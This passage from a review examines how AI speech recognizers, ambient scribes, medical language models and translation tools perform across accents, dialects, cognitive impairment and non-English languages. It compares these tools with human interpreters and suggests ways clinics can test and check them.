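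Newer recognizers make far fewer errors, but the gap between Black and White speakers remains. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine of them on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the results. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate, had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. Its three-to-one ratio is worse than the 2020 average, yet no other recognizer tested made fewer errors for Black speakers. Developers should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the ratio. Among the three socioeconomic groups in the study, the group with the most errors had 1.1 to 2.2 times as many as the group with the fewest, depending on the recognizer.

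A speech recognizer can do well on one comparison and badly on another. OpenAI's widely used Whisper large-v3 had nearly equal error rates for Black and White speakers, 10.2% and 9.4%. On a different set of recordings, its error rate for Indian accents was 19.0%, while a smaller version of Whisper had a rate of 13.2% for the same accents. Half of the larger model's errors on these recordings were words the speaker hadn't said.

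Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognizers released from 2021 to 2025 to see whether such gaps shrink over time. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard US or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and was widest for Vietnamese speakers of English. It narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look large. Because the recognizers came from different developers, the results do not show that any one company failed to improve its product. However, a newer model can be much worse for some speakers, since the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points between generations. A clinic should therefore repeat its subgroup tests whenever the vendor changes the recognizer.

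Making a model larger does not reliably remove the effect of dialect either. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Shortening final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly led to errors in the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recognizer made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink. Even a one-word error can matter in a clinic. If a patient says "I skipped my pill" without the "t" sound at the end of "skipped", the transcript may read "I skip my pill", which describes a habit instead of one missed dose.

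Broad accent labels can also hide differences in accuracy. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but two or three times as high for West and North African accents. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recognizers on role-played calls in 14 English accents, and even recognizers with good averages had large gaps between their best and worst accents. By contrast, in the dictation test of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), messages in a mostly South Asian accent had about the same error rate as the rest. But there were only 25 such messages, from a reader who was deliberately mixing accents, and 16 of them had a fan running in the background.

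### Long pauses and halting speech

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper had invented text in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Later work suggests that silence can trigger such errors. Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence at a random point in each recording, making it a quarter longer. With the smallest version of Whisper they tested, the error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. Silence hardly affected two newer families of speech recognizer, Qwen3-ASR and Canary, but a third, Granite, got worse as the silences grew longer. Because the silences were artificial, these results cannot show how well the newer models would transcribe people with aphasia.

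On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 made 495 insertions of text that no one spoke. Of these, 43% were loops that repeated the same words, and about 9% were new content that altered the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Loops are easy to spot, but a plausible sentence in a note is more dangerous because a clinician has no reason to question it.

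For cognitive decline, the most detailed figures come from Germany. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 208 people doing standard speaking tasks at nine memory clinics. The table gives the average word error rates of two recognizers.

| Task | Recognizer | Healthy | Mild cognitive impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | Whisper large-v3 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
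| Describing a picture | Whisper large-v3 | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Retelling the story from memory | Whisper large-v3 | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Retelling the story from memory | Parakeet | 11.7% | 19.1% | 37.4% |

When retelling a story, the task closest to telling a doctor what happened last week, people with dementia had between a quarter and more than a third of their words recognized incorrectly. Difficulty finding words cannot fully explain this, because the error rate also tripled when participants read from a text. Animal naming was an exception to the pattern, as Whisper made more errors for participants with mild impairment than for those with dementia.

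Error rates could well be higher in an ordinary clinic, because the participants spoke in quiet rooms and the study admitted only people with enough verbal ability to do the tasks. The study also excluded people with Parkinson's disease or major cerebrovascular disease, both common causes of slurred speech, so a developer cannot use these figures to predict errors for these patients.

A larger model may help more with this gap than with dialect. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) compared two sizes of Whisper on commands to a voice assistant. Both made more errors for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, but the gap was smaller with the larger model. However, short scripted commands are much easier to transcribe than a medical history.

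### Switching languages and working with interpreters

Bilingual patients often change language in the middle of a sentence. *Ambient AI Documentation in Mixed-Language Encounters* tested a scribe on 24 re-enacted primary care conversations. The median error rate, counting both languages, was 4% when speakers mixed Spanish and English and 9% when they mixed Mandarin and English, with outliers as high as 67%. The medians are good, but the outlier transcripts are nearly useless. In the Mandarin conversations, the scribe often dropped words at the point where the speaker switched. It also sometimes translated speech instead of transcribing it. *Ambient scribe in general practice* studied real consultations and found lower-quality summaries for patients who switched languages, but no differences by age, background or education.

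With an interpreter, the scribe records most statements twice, and the two versions may differ. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five clinical scenarios in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, the clinician and the interpreter, and the team ran the recordings through two commercial scribes from unnamed vendors in August 2025. Scribe A officially supported Spanish, and scribe B used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many of the interpreter's errors ended up in the notes.

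| Interpreter's errors | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions (9) | 6 | 7 |
| Substitutions (7) | 4 | 4 |
| Additions (4) | 1 | 1 |
| All errors (20) | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| Errors in the patient's words (10) | 8 | 10 |
| Errors in the clinician's words (10) | 3 | 2 |

In one scenario, a parent said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, but the interpreter left out the wheezing. Scribe A picked it up from the parent's Spanish, while scribe B recorded only the cough. In another, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had neither, although nobody had asked the patient about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding.

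Some errors that stayed out of the notes could still have harmed the patient. A clinician advised two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes gave the correct six hours, so Rabotin and colleagues did not count the error as carried over. But the instructions the patient heard would allow about six grams a day, when the usual maximum is four, and someone reading the note later would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

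The rates are rough because they are based on 20 scripted errors. Excluding cases where a note wrongly recorded a denial would lower the rates to 45% and 55%. The study also didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would also have written down the interpreter's version, and scribe A sometimes did better than that. The study therefore shows that scribes pass on interpreters' errors, but not that using scribes makes notes worse.

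Clinicians could avoid some of these problems by turning the scribe off, and early data suggested that they did. According to Wolfe and Welsh, the first report from Stanford's emergency department found that scribe use was concentrated in visits without an interpreter. Later data from Preiksaitis and colleagues, through March 2026, show a much smaller difference. Physicians used the scribe in 369 of 2,187 visits that needed an interpreter (16.9%) and in 1,512 of 8,157 other visits (18.5%). The shares were 18.6% for English, 17.4% for Spanish and 15.2% for all other languages. These figures do not adjust for how ill the patients were or where in the department doctors saw them, and the difference between interpreter visits and other visits could be due to chance.

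*Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* pooled 32 studies and found that professionals interpreted in only 29% of the emergency department visits that needed an interpreter, and in 16% of those with adult patients. *Use of Untrained Interpreters in the Inpatient Setting* (2026) notes that relatives and bilingual staff still fill in, despite federal rules. An AI scribe that works well with a trained interpreter may do worse with a relative who summarizes, argues and answers for the patient. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* already reported extensive editing after visits in other languages, so a scribe may save them little time there.

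### How transcripts become training data

Developers can train later models on transcripts of visits, as they did for the first version of AMIE. AMIE's developers left out visits with a third speaker. A dataset built from AI scribes' recordings would also lack every visit in which the doctor turned the scribe off.

Developers also clean the text before training, which can turn a known gap into a false statement. Human transcribers mark a word they cannot make out with a tag such as "[INAUDIBLE]", and developers may delete these tags so the model does not learn to produce them. "I have [INAUDIBLE] chest pain" then becomes "I have chest pain", even if the missing word was "no". Keeping the tag is safer, as is leaving the whole sentence out of training and counting how many sentences each group of patients loses.

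Cleaning a transcript also removes hesitation, which may be a symptom of cognitive decline. The transcribers for Braun and colleagues recorded pause lengths, filler sounds, broken-off words and unintelligible passages, though they changed dialect into standard German. Most training transcripts keep far less detail, so a patient who searched ten seconds for the word "kitchen" looks the same as one who said it at once. A model trained on such text has few examples from which to learn to wait for an answer. The word error rate does not measure this loss, because researchers usually delete fillers before calculating it, as Braun and colleagues did.

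Developers should keep short sounds that carry meaning when they clean a transcript. "Mm-hm" can be a patient's complete answer to "Are you allergic to penicillin?" Developers should check what was said just before such a sound when deciding whether to delete it.

### Checks and fixes

Keeping the audio for a limited time makes most other checks possible. If the interpreter leaves out a symptom and the scribe relies on the interpreter, the note matches the English conversation and looks correct. Only someone who understands both languages and can listen to the recording will find the error. Because a voice can identify a person, audio is more sensitive than a note, and clinics need consent, restricted access and a fixed date for deletion.

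Many speech recognizers give each word or segment a confidence score, which an AI scribe can use to highlight doubtful passages for the clinician. Highlighting is most useful for medicines, doses and negations, but it will not catch invented text that has a high confidence score. Developers should measure what share of serious errors the highlighting catches in each patient group, because a threshold that suits fluent English speakers may highlight half of another patient's words or almost none.

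Before the patient leaves, the clinician can read the main points of the note aloud, through the interpreter if there is one, and ask the patient to correct them. This would probably reveal the water pill error. To catch the Tylenol error, the clinician would also have to ask the patient to repeat the instructions in her own words. Rabotin and colleagues did not test either step. A patient with memory loss may agree with whatever she hears, so the clinician should also check her list of medicines against the bottles or pharmacy records. The note should say which answers came from a relative.

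Local testing matters because published averages may not reflect how well a scribe works for a clinic's own patients. Ekstrom reviewed six real-world evaluations of scribes, and none reported results by language and demographic group. Ekstrom recommends first measuring word errors by language, accent and dialect, then checking whether the scribe credits speech to the right person, and then looking for clinical details missing from the note. This order helps show whether a clinic needs a better microphone, a different recognizer or a different summarizer.

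An LLM can help sort transcription errors by clinical impact. Ellis and colleagues set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to do this, and it matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of 50 test cases. The two clinicians' own first ratings matched the agreed rating in 94% and 80% of cases. The model needs a correct transcript for comparison, so it can speed up an audit but cannot catch errors during a visit.

If the tests show a gap, further training on local speech (fine-tuning) may narrow it. In the study of African-accented English, fine-tuning cut the error rate for separating speakers from 21.3% to 10.7%. Wolfe and Welsh describe two studies in which fine-tuning reduced but did not close gaps in speech recognition between groups.

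A local test also has to be large enough to find rare but serious errors. If a clinic checks 30 visits in Vietnamese and finds no serious errors, they could still occur in up to about 10% of such visits. If it checks 100 and finds none, they could still occur in up to about 3%. A clinic that sees few Vietnamese speakers could pool its recordings with those of neighboring clinics that use the same scribe, or have a person check every note until it has enough recordings.

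## Patients who do not speak English: testing the model and choosing between translation and interpreters

The 78-year-old woman with chest pain speaks mostly Vietnamese. Her clinic can use a conversational diagnostic tool in Vietnamese, use translation software with an English-language tool, or call an interpreter. The choice depends partly on how well the model works in Vietnamese, but most evaluations of medical LLMs use only English.

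### Testing a model in several languages

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful multilingual tests so far. The team took 1,000 English items from nine medical datasets and translated them into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two bilingual medical experts checked each translation against the English and corrected it where necessary. The work took 23 experts two years. Some items are multiple-choice exam questions, some ask whether one medical statement follows from or contradicts another, and the rest are health questions that need a written answer.

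The team tested 14 models on the first two kinds of item and 10 of those models on the items that required written answers. A second LLM graded the written answers from 1 to 5.

| Language | Average loss of accuracy compared with English | Written answers graded below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
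| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

Chen and colleagues count Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages, meaning that developers have less digital text and labelled data in them. The test included five proprietary models: Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These models were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in the three lower-resource languages than in the other six. They still answered 79% to 84% of the lower-resource items correctly, while none of the other nine models got above 60%. Because Thai caused few problems, a model with an average loss of 5.5 points could have lost more than that in Zulu.

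Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these gaps. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, which anyone can download, both scored about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen's gap was 26.8 points and Gemma's was 9.7. The three models with extra medical training still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so that training did not make up for their weaker Zulu.

The comparison between proprietary and downloadable models is not quite even, since three of the five proprietary models date from 2026 and all the general-purpose downloadable ones date from 2024 or 2025. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, four of them low-resource, on a benchmark called GlobMed-Bench. The best downloadable model, gpt-oss-120B, averaged 74.7%, close to the 77.3% of the best proprietary one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues also trained small models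 on medical material in all 12 languages and raised their accuracy by nearly 40% on average, which suggests that medical training helps more when it includes the patient's language. A clinic that wants to run a model on its own servers can therefore consider downloadable models, but it should test the exact version it plans to use.

The written answers in *HealMed* better show what a patient would notice. Half of the Swahili and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in another language. These figures combine all ten models, eight of which were downloadable or medically specialized, so they overstate the risk with the strongest models. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones.

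The grades are uncertain. When medical experts regraded 45 answers in each of three languages, the LLM grader's average was almost identical to theirs in Thai but 0.44 points lower in Chinese and 0.76 lower in Japanese. The team did not run this check in Swahili or Zulu, the languages with the worst results. A clinic that uses an LLM to grade answers should have a clinician who speaks the language regrade a sample.

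Neither *HealMed* nor GlobMed-Bench includes Vietnamese.

### Why machine-translated tests mislead

Building a test by running English questions through translation software is cheap, but the score then reflects the software's mistakes as well as the model's. Suppose the software turns "nasogastric tube" into "test tube". A model that reads the language perfectly may then choose the wrong answer and score too low. Translation can also make a test too easy. Software tends to keep English sentence patterns and translate medical terms literally, and a model trained mostly on English may handle that wording better than the way people really speak.

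Chen and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same models on the text before and after expert review. The experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average and changed only about 5% of the words. Accuracy still shifted by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. Some of that may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Scores for written answers were lower with the reviewed text in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The LLM grader may have scored answers higher when they matched the literal wording of the machine translation.

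The language in which a test was first written also affects the results. Yang and colleagues found large performance gaps between English and most other languages on questions first written in English. On questions first written in Spanish, the gaps among high-resource languages were much smaller. Part of English's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from how researchers build the tests. Models performed badly in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu on both sets of questions.

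Test questions translated from English, however accurately, may not be the ones patients would ask in their own language. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in English and Chinese on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary infections. Accuracy was 95.3% in English and 93.8% in Chinese, and language had no significant effect. But the questions came from an English collection, and the researchers acknowledge that Chinese speakers might not ask them. The scores were also so high that the test had little room to show a difference between the languages.

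A better local test starts with questions patients have asked in their own language, and bilingual clinicians then translate these into English for comparison. The reviewers should know how local clinicians talk. A Thai clinician told Chen and colleagues that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation and that doctors use the English words, so a sentence entirely in Thai can be harder to understand.

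### Diagnosis in French and triage in Polish

Two studies from 2026 used clinical vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient, to test models' reasoning as well as their final answers. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 French vignettes across 16 specialties, and two physicians translated them into English. The physicians then graded five models' responses on an 18-point scale, with three points for the diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning.

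OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference between English and French. The other four models did better in English, by 0.37 points for DeepSeek-R1, 0.49 for GPT-4-Turbo, 0.78 for the medical model BioMistral-7B and 0.91 for Llama-3.1-405B. Llama was the only model whose final diagnoses were significantly worse in French. The other three lost points on reasoning, for example by leaving out other conditions that could explain the symptoms. A clinician who reads that reasoning to decide what to rule out would get less help in French, even when the first diagnosis is right.

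o3's median score was the maximum 18 points in both languages. This is encouraging, but harder cases might have revealed a gap.

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 vignettes based on real patients, in Polish and English. The models' tasks included deciding whether each patient needed to go to hospital. GPT-5 had almost the same total score in both languages, while Qwen2.5 scored 6.7 points lower in Polish on a 24-point scale. Bielik, a model built for Polish, did no better in Polish than in English and scored far below GPT-5 in both.

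| Model | Correct triage in English | Correct triage in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.0% or 93.1% (the paper gives both) | 75.9% |
| OpenBioLLM | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Bielik | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Meditron3 | 76.7% | 83.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. GPT-5's drop amounts to about two patients. A developer would need a separate set of about 390 cases in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 93% to 87%. Using the same cases in both languages would cut that to a little over 200, if the model got 8% of them wrong only in Polish and 2% only in English. The developer should also count the two kinds of triage error separately, because sending home a patient who needs a hospital bed is usually far more dangerous than admitting one who doesn't.

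### What exam questions and vignettes leave out

Bazoge and colleagues put every fact needed for the diagnosis into the vignette, so the models never had to gather information, which is most of what happens in a patient interview. In *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators, people who accompany Spanish-speaking patients, interpret for them or help them with forms and computers. One navigator, a native Spanish speaker from Mexico, recalled a student who described his condition as "falling asleep" when she was trying to explain seizures. He used a different word for seizures from the one she knew. A vignette would have supplied the medical term, but a tool interviewing him might have asked about tiredness instead.

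Mistakes can also build up over a conversation. If a tool misunderstands the second answer, it may choose the wrong third question and never reach the symptom that matters. *HealMed* cannot detect this because each item is a single question and answer. Yang and colleagues also ran 30 samples from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, in six languages. Differences between languages persisted, but 30 samples are too few to rank the languages. In HealthBench, the model also writes only the next reply in a conversation someone else has already written.

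A closer test would use native speakers from the clinic's patient population. Those who also speak English could play the same case once in each language, or pairs of speakers could share a case. They would work from a plain description of how the patient feels and choose their own words. Bilingual clinicians would check which symptoms the tool identified, whether it interpreted them correctly, and how urgent it rated the case. Running the test first with typed answers and then with speech would show how many errors come from speech recognition.

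### Three ways to hold the conversation

The table compares the three options. The prices and the 9.7-second delay come from *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of a translation app built at UTHealth Houston.

| Route | Cost of language support | Delay | Typical errors | Who can catch them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model speaks the patient's language | No separate charge | The model's usual response time | Misread idioms, wrong medical terms, lapses into English | The patient, if the tool repeats back what it understood; a bilingual reviewer afterwards |
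| Machine translation around an English-speaking tool or clinician | $0.03 to $0.04 per 10 minutes | 9.7 seconds per message | Reversed or missing clauses, wrong medical terms, unnatural speech | Usually neither speaker; a bilingual reviewer who has both versions |
| Human interpreter by phone or video | $6.90 to $10.60 per 10 minutes | The wait for an interpreter, then time to repeat each statement | Omissions, substitutions, unfamiliar dialect | The interpreter, by asking again; a bilingual relative or clinician |

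A half-hour visit would cost about $21 to $32 with an interpreter and about 10 cents with the app. The app's 9.7-second delay is more of a problem than Singh and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a normal conversational pause, but people usually answer each other within about a second. Over 40 messages, the delay would add about six and a half minutes, and a patient with early dementia may have forgotten her question by the time she hears the reply.

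Whether to translate for a model depends on how much worse it performs in the patient's language than in English. GPT-5 did equally well overall in Polish and English, so translation would add cost and a new source of error for little benefit. Qwen2.5 lost more than a quarter of the available points in Polish, and a good translation might recover most of them. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues suggest investigating translation for models that do much better in English, though they warn about privacy, delay and translation errors. They did not test it. A developer can test it by running the same Polish cases with and without translation.

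*HealMed* gives some reason to try the same approach with Zulu. Experts rated the machine translations into Zulu 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, yet nine of the 14 models lost at least 20 points in Zulu. The translation software may therefore handle Zulu better than many medical models do. But it was translating polished written English, and a clinic would also need it to translate a patient's spoken Zulu into English.

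The two AI routes in the table are less distinct than they appear. Chen and colleagues studied how one medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, handled questions in Thai. In all seven answers with visible reasoning, the model reasoned mainly in English, even when it gave its final answer in Thai. Some meaning may therefore still be lost on the way into English when a patient talks to a model directly in Thai.

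### AI and human interpreters in spoken conversation

LingualAI, the Houston app, converts speech to text, cleans up the text using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary, translates it, and reads the translation aloud. Singh and colleagues wrote scripts for three ear, nose and throat visits, totaling 33 lines of dialogue, and English and Spanish speakers recorded them. The app and two certified interpreters each translated the recordings. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the translations on 12 five-point scales without being told which came from the app.

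The researchers decided in advance to count the app as no worse than the interpreters if it trailed them by at most 0.3 points. By that standard, it was no worse on medical terms (4.75 against 4.81), meaning (4.70 against 4.82) and completeness. It fell short on the other nine scales, including clarity (4.36 against 4.88) and fluency (3.72 against 4.86). The raters probably recognized the synthetic voice, which may have lowered the app's scores for delivery. They also often disagreed, and only four of the nine rated the last scenario.

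High average ratings do not rule out dangerous errors. If one line in 33 reversed the original meaning and scored 1 while every other line scored 5, the average would still be 4.88. Anyone choosing between an app and an interpreter needs to know how often each makes an error that could hurt someone.

In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) counted such errors in translations of 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded visits. The passages averaged about 79 words and included every "um" and false start. A researcher read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026, and one trained interpreter per language translated the original recording. Professional translators who had not seen the English translated all the results back into English, and a clinician judged which mistakes mattered medically.

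| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically important error, out of 14 | Interpreter: passages with a clinically important error, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one passage, the doctor's instruction to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning" in translation. Another mistranslation replaced an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, with a remark about "self-prevention". Both sound like things a doctor might say, so the patient has little reason to question them.

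The overall gap is far too large to be due to chance, although the paper's abstract and results section give different test statistics for it. The figures for single languages are much less certain. Two errors in 14 Vietnamese passages are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 40%, and the interpreter made only one fewer error. Translating the passages back into English may also have introduced some errors. Because each language had only one interpreter, the difficulty of Amharic can't be separated from the skill of the person who translated it. The interpreters had completed four-week courses but were not nationally certified, so certified interpreters might do better.

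Small error rates add up over a visit. Across Spanish and Vietnamese, Google Translate made a clinically important error in 14.3% of passages, and the interpreters made one in 3.6%. If a doctor speaks ten passages like these and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one important error is about 79% with Google Translate and 30% with an interpreter. It is therefore worth having the patient explain the plan in her own words, whichever is used.

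The results do not contradict those for LingualAI, because the two studies tested different things. Singh and colleagues tested a purpose-built medical app on scripted sentences in Spanish, while Feinberg and colleagues tested a general-purpose app on unscripted speech, mostly in languages with less training data than Spanish. Neither study included a patient trying to describe unfamiliar symptoms in a noisy room. Feinberg and colleagues translated only what doctors said, so they did not measure how often the app would mistranslate a patient's answer.

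### Written discharge instructions

If staff have time, they can check written instructions for mistakes before the patient reads them. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) notes that professional translation takes 90 to 120 minutes at best and often several days, by which time the patient has gone home.

The team divided 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated them, and other translators graded the translations without knowing which came from the software. The table gives the share of translations with at least one error that could delay or worsen care or harm the patient.

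| Language | AI, by section | Professional, by section | AI, by full set of instructions | Professional, by full set of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish the AI was about as safe as the professionals, though 34 full sets are too few to rule out a real difference. With the AI's Somali translations, almost every family would have received at least one potentially harmful error. The professional translations are also worrying, since more than a third of the Vietnamese instructions and over half of the Chinese ones contained such an error. A second reader would be useful even for human translations.

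The hospital tried to improve the software by training it on the hospital's own translated leaflets. Bilingual staff preferred the retrained version for Vietnamese (433 documents), but not for Spanish (1,917) or Chinese (216). The vendor did not offer this training for Somali, the language in which the software most needed improvement. Local training can therefore widen the gap between languages if a hospital uses it wherever it is available.

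The hospital preferred Azure AI Translator, which is specialized translation software, to an LLM, partly because staff feared that an LLM would invent text. It had compared the two on only two sets of instructions per language. Newer evidence suggests that LLMs translate well into Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 sets of instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two physicians and two interpreters gave the translations average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. They flagged only one translation, for its word for "concussion", and then accepted the word as a regional variant. The study did not include human translations for comparison.

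There is little evidence on LLMs for other languages. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short sets of instructions. Professional translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations. Copilot and Google Translate each made such errors in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. None of the three tools made any in Vietnamese, in sharp contrast to the Seattle results. But the instructions had at most 109 words, compared with a median of 243 in Seattle, and a single translator graded each language. A tool that often makes potentially harmful errors could still translate four short sets without one, so these results don't justify giving a Vietnamese-speaking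 patient an unchecked translation.

### Barriers that translation does not remove

Huang and colleagues showed the navigators six short picture stories about patients using AI and asked what would happen in real life. The navigators gave secondhand accounts about Spanish speakers, many of them undocumented immigrants. These accounts cannot show how common each problem is, but they do explain why a correct translation may not be enough.

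The clinic may have the wrong language on file. Some patients from Guatemala speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al or K'iche' but ask for Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to find. A tool that performs well in Spanish would then pass its subgroup test and still fail these patients. Staff can ask which language the patient speaks at home and whether she would prefer to use it if an interpreter were available. Dialect causes smaller problems. Words for body parts such as the stomach or chest vary between countries, so a tool should ask the patient to point, or to choose from a picture, before recording where the pain is.

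Patients may also hold back information. One navigator said that families who share a bed with their baby often tell the doctor they use a crib, because they know that is the expected answer. When she is in the room, she asks what a family should keep in mind if they do share a bed, and the doctor can then give safer advice. A human or AI translator would pass on the false answer. Before asking where the baby sleeps, a conversational tool could similarly mention that many families share a bed.

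Several navigators described patients who nod along out of respect for the doctor and leave without understanding. Asking them "Do you understand?" will not reveal this, even in perfect Spanish. One navigator reminds patients of questions they raised with her beforehand. A tool that interviews patients before a visit could save their questions and show them to the clinician, which would help even if the tool's medical reasoning were mediocre.

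Some patients are unwilling to give personal details to any digital system because they fear immigration enforcement, although one navigator said the families he works with rarely think about privacy. Huang and colleagues recommend letting people use a tool without identifying themselves and storing as little data as possible. This conflicts with keeping recordings, which clinics need to check translations. A clinic could keep recordings only from patients who agree, but its audits would then miss the most fearful patients, so it should also recruit volunteers to test the tool with invented details.

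Some patients cannot read in any language, and others have old phones or unreliable internet. One navigator made a flyer with a code that families could scan to hear information in Q'anjob'al, then found that many did not know how to scan it.

### Matching the route to the language and the stakes

A workable rule is to use AI alone only when the clinic has tested the tool in the patient's language and a mistake would be easy to correct. Otherwise, a qualified person should interpret or check the translation. In testing, bilingual reviewers should count the tool's serious errors in that language and compare them with a professional's. If patients will speak to the tool, the test should use speech. By that standard, AI alone may be acceptable for many tasks in Spanish but, on present evidence, for few in Vietnamese.

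| Task | Tool tested and close to professionals in this language | Tool untested or clearly worse in this language |
|---|---|---|
| Booking, directions, opening hours | AI alone | AI with short sentences and a repeat-back, or an interpreter |
| Symptom interview before a visit | AI in the patient's language, then a clinician confirms the main points through an interpreter | Interpreter from the start |
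| Diagnosis, consent, new medicines, bad news | Interpreter | Interpreter |
| Written discharge instructions | AI draft that a qualified translator checks | Professional translation; an interpreter explains the plan before the patient leaves |

If the woman mentions an urgent symptom such as chest pain while booking an appointment, the tool should bring in a clinician and an interpreter at once. Singh and colleagues propose similar triggers for LingualAI, including high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms, low confidence and a request from either speaker, but they have not tested how well these work. Low confidence is the least dependable trigger because software can assign high confidence to a wrong translation, so a clinic should also send certain topics, such as doses and allergies, to an interpreter automatically.

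When the tool communicates directly in the patient's language, it should repeat the symptoms it has recorded back to her before it sends a summary to the clinician. The clinic should save both the original conversation and the English version so that a bilingual reviewer can compare them.

### When no interpreter is available

The case for AI interpretation is strongest where the realistic alternative is a relative interpreting, gestures or no help at all. Feinberg and colleagues note that rural hospitals and community clinics are often short of qualified interpreters, and they cite research in which untrained interpreters made more clinically important errors than professionals. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. An imperfect translation may well help such patients more than English instructions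 or none. Waiting for an interpreter also has risks, since a doctor who learns within a minute that a patient's chest pain began an hour ago and that she takes a blood thinner can treat her sooner.

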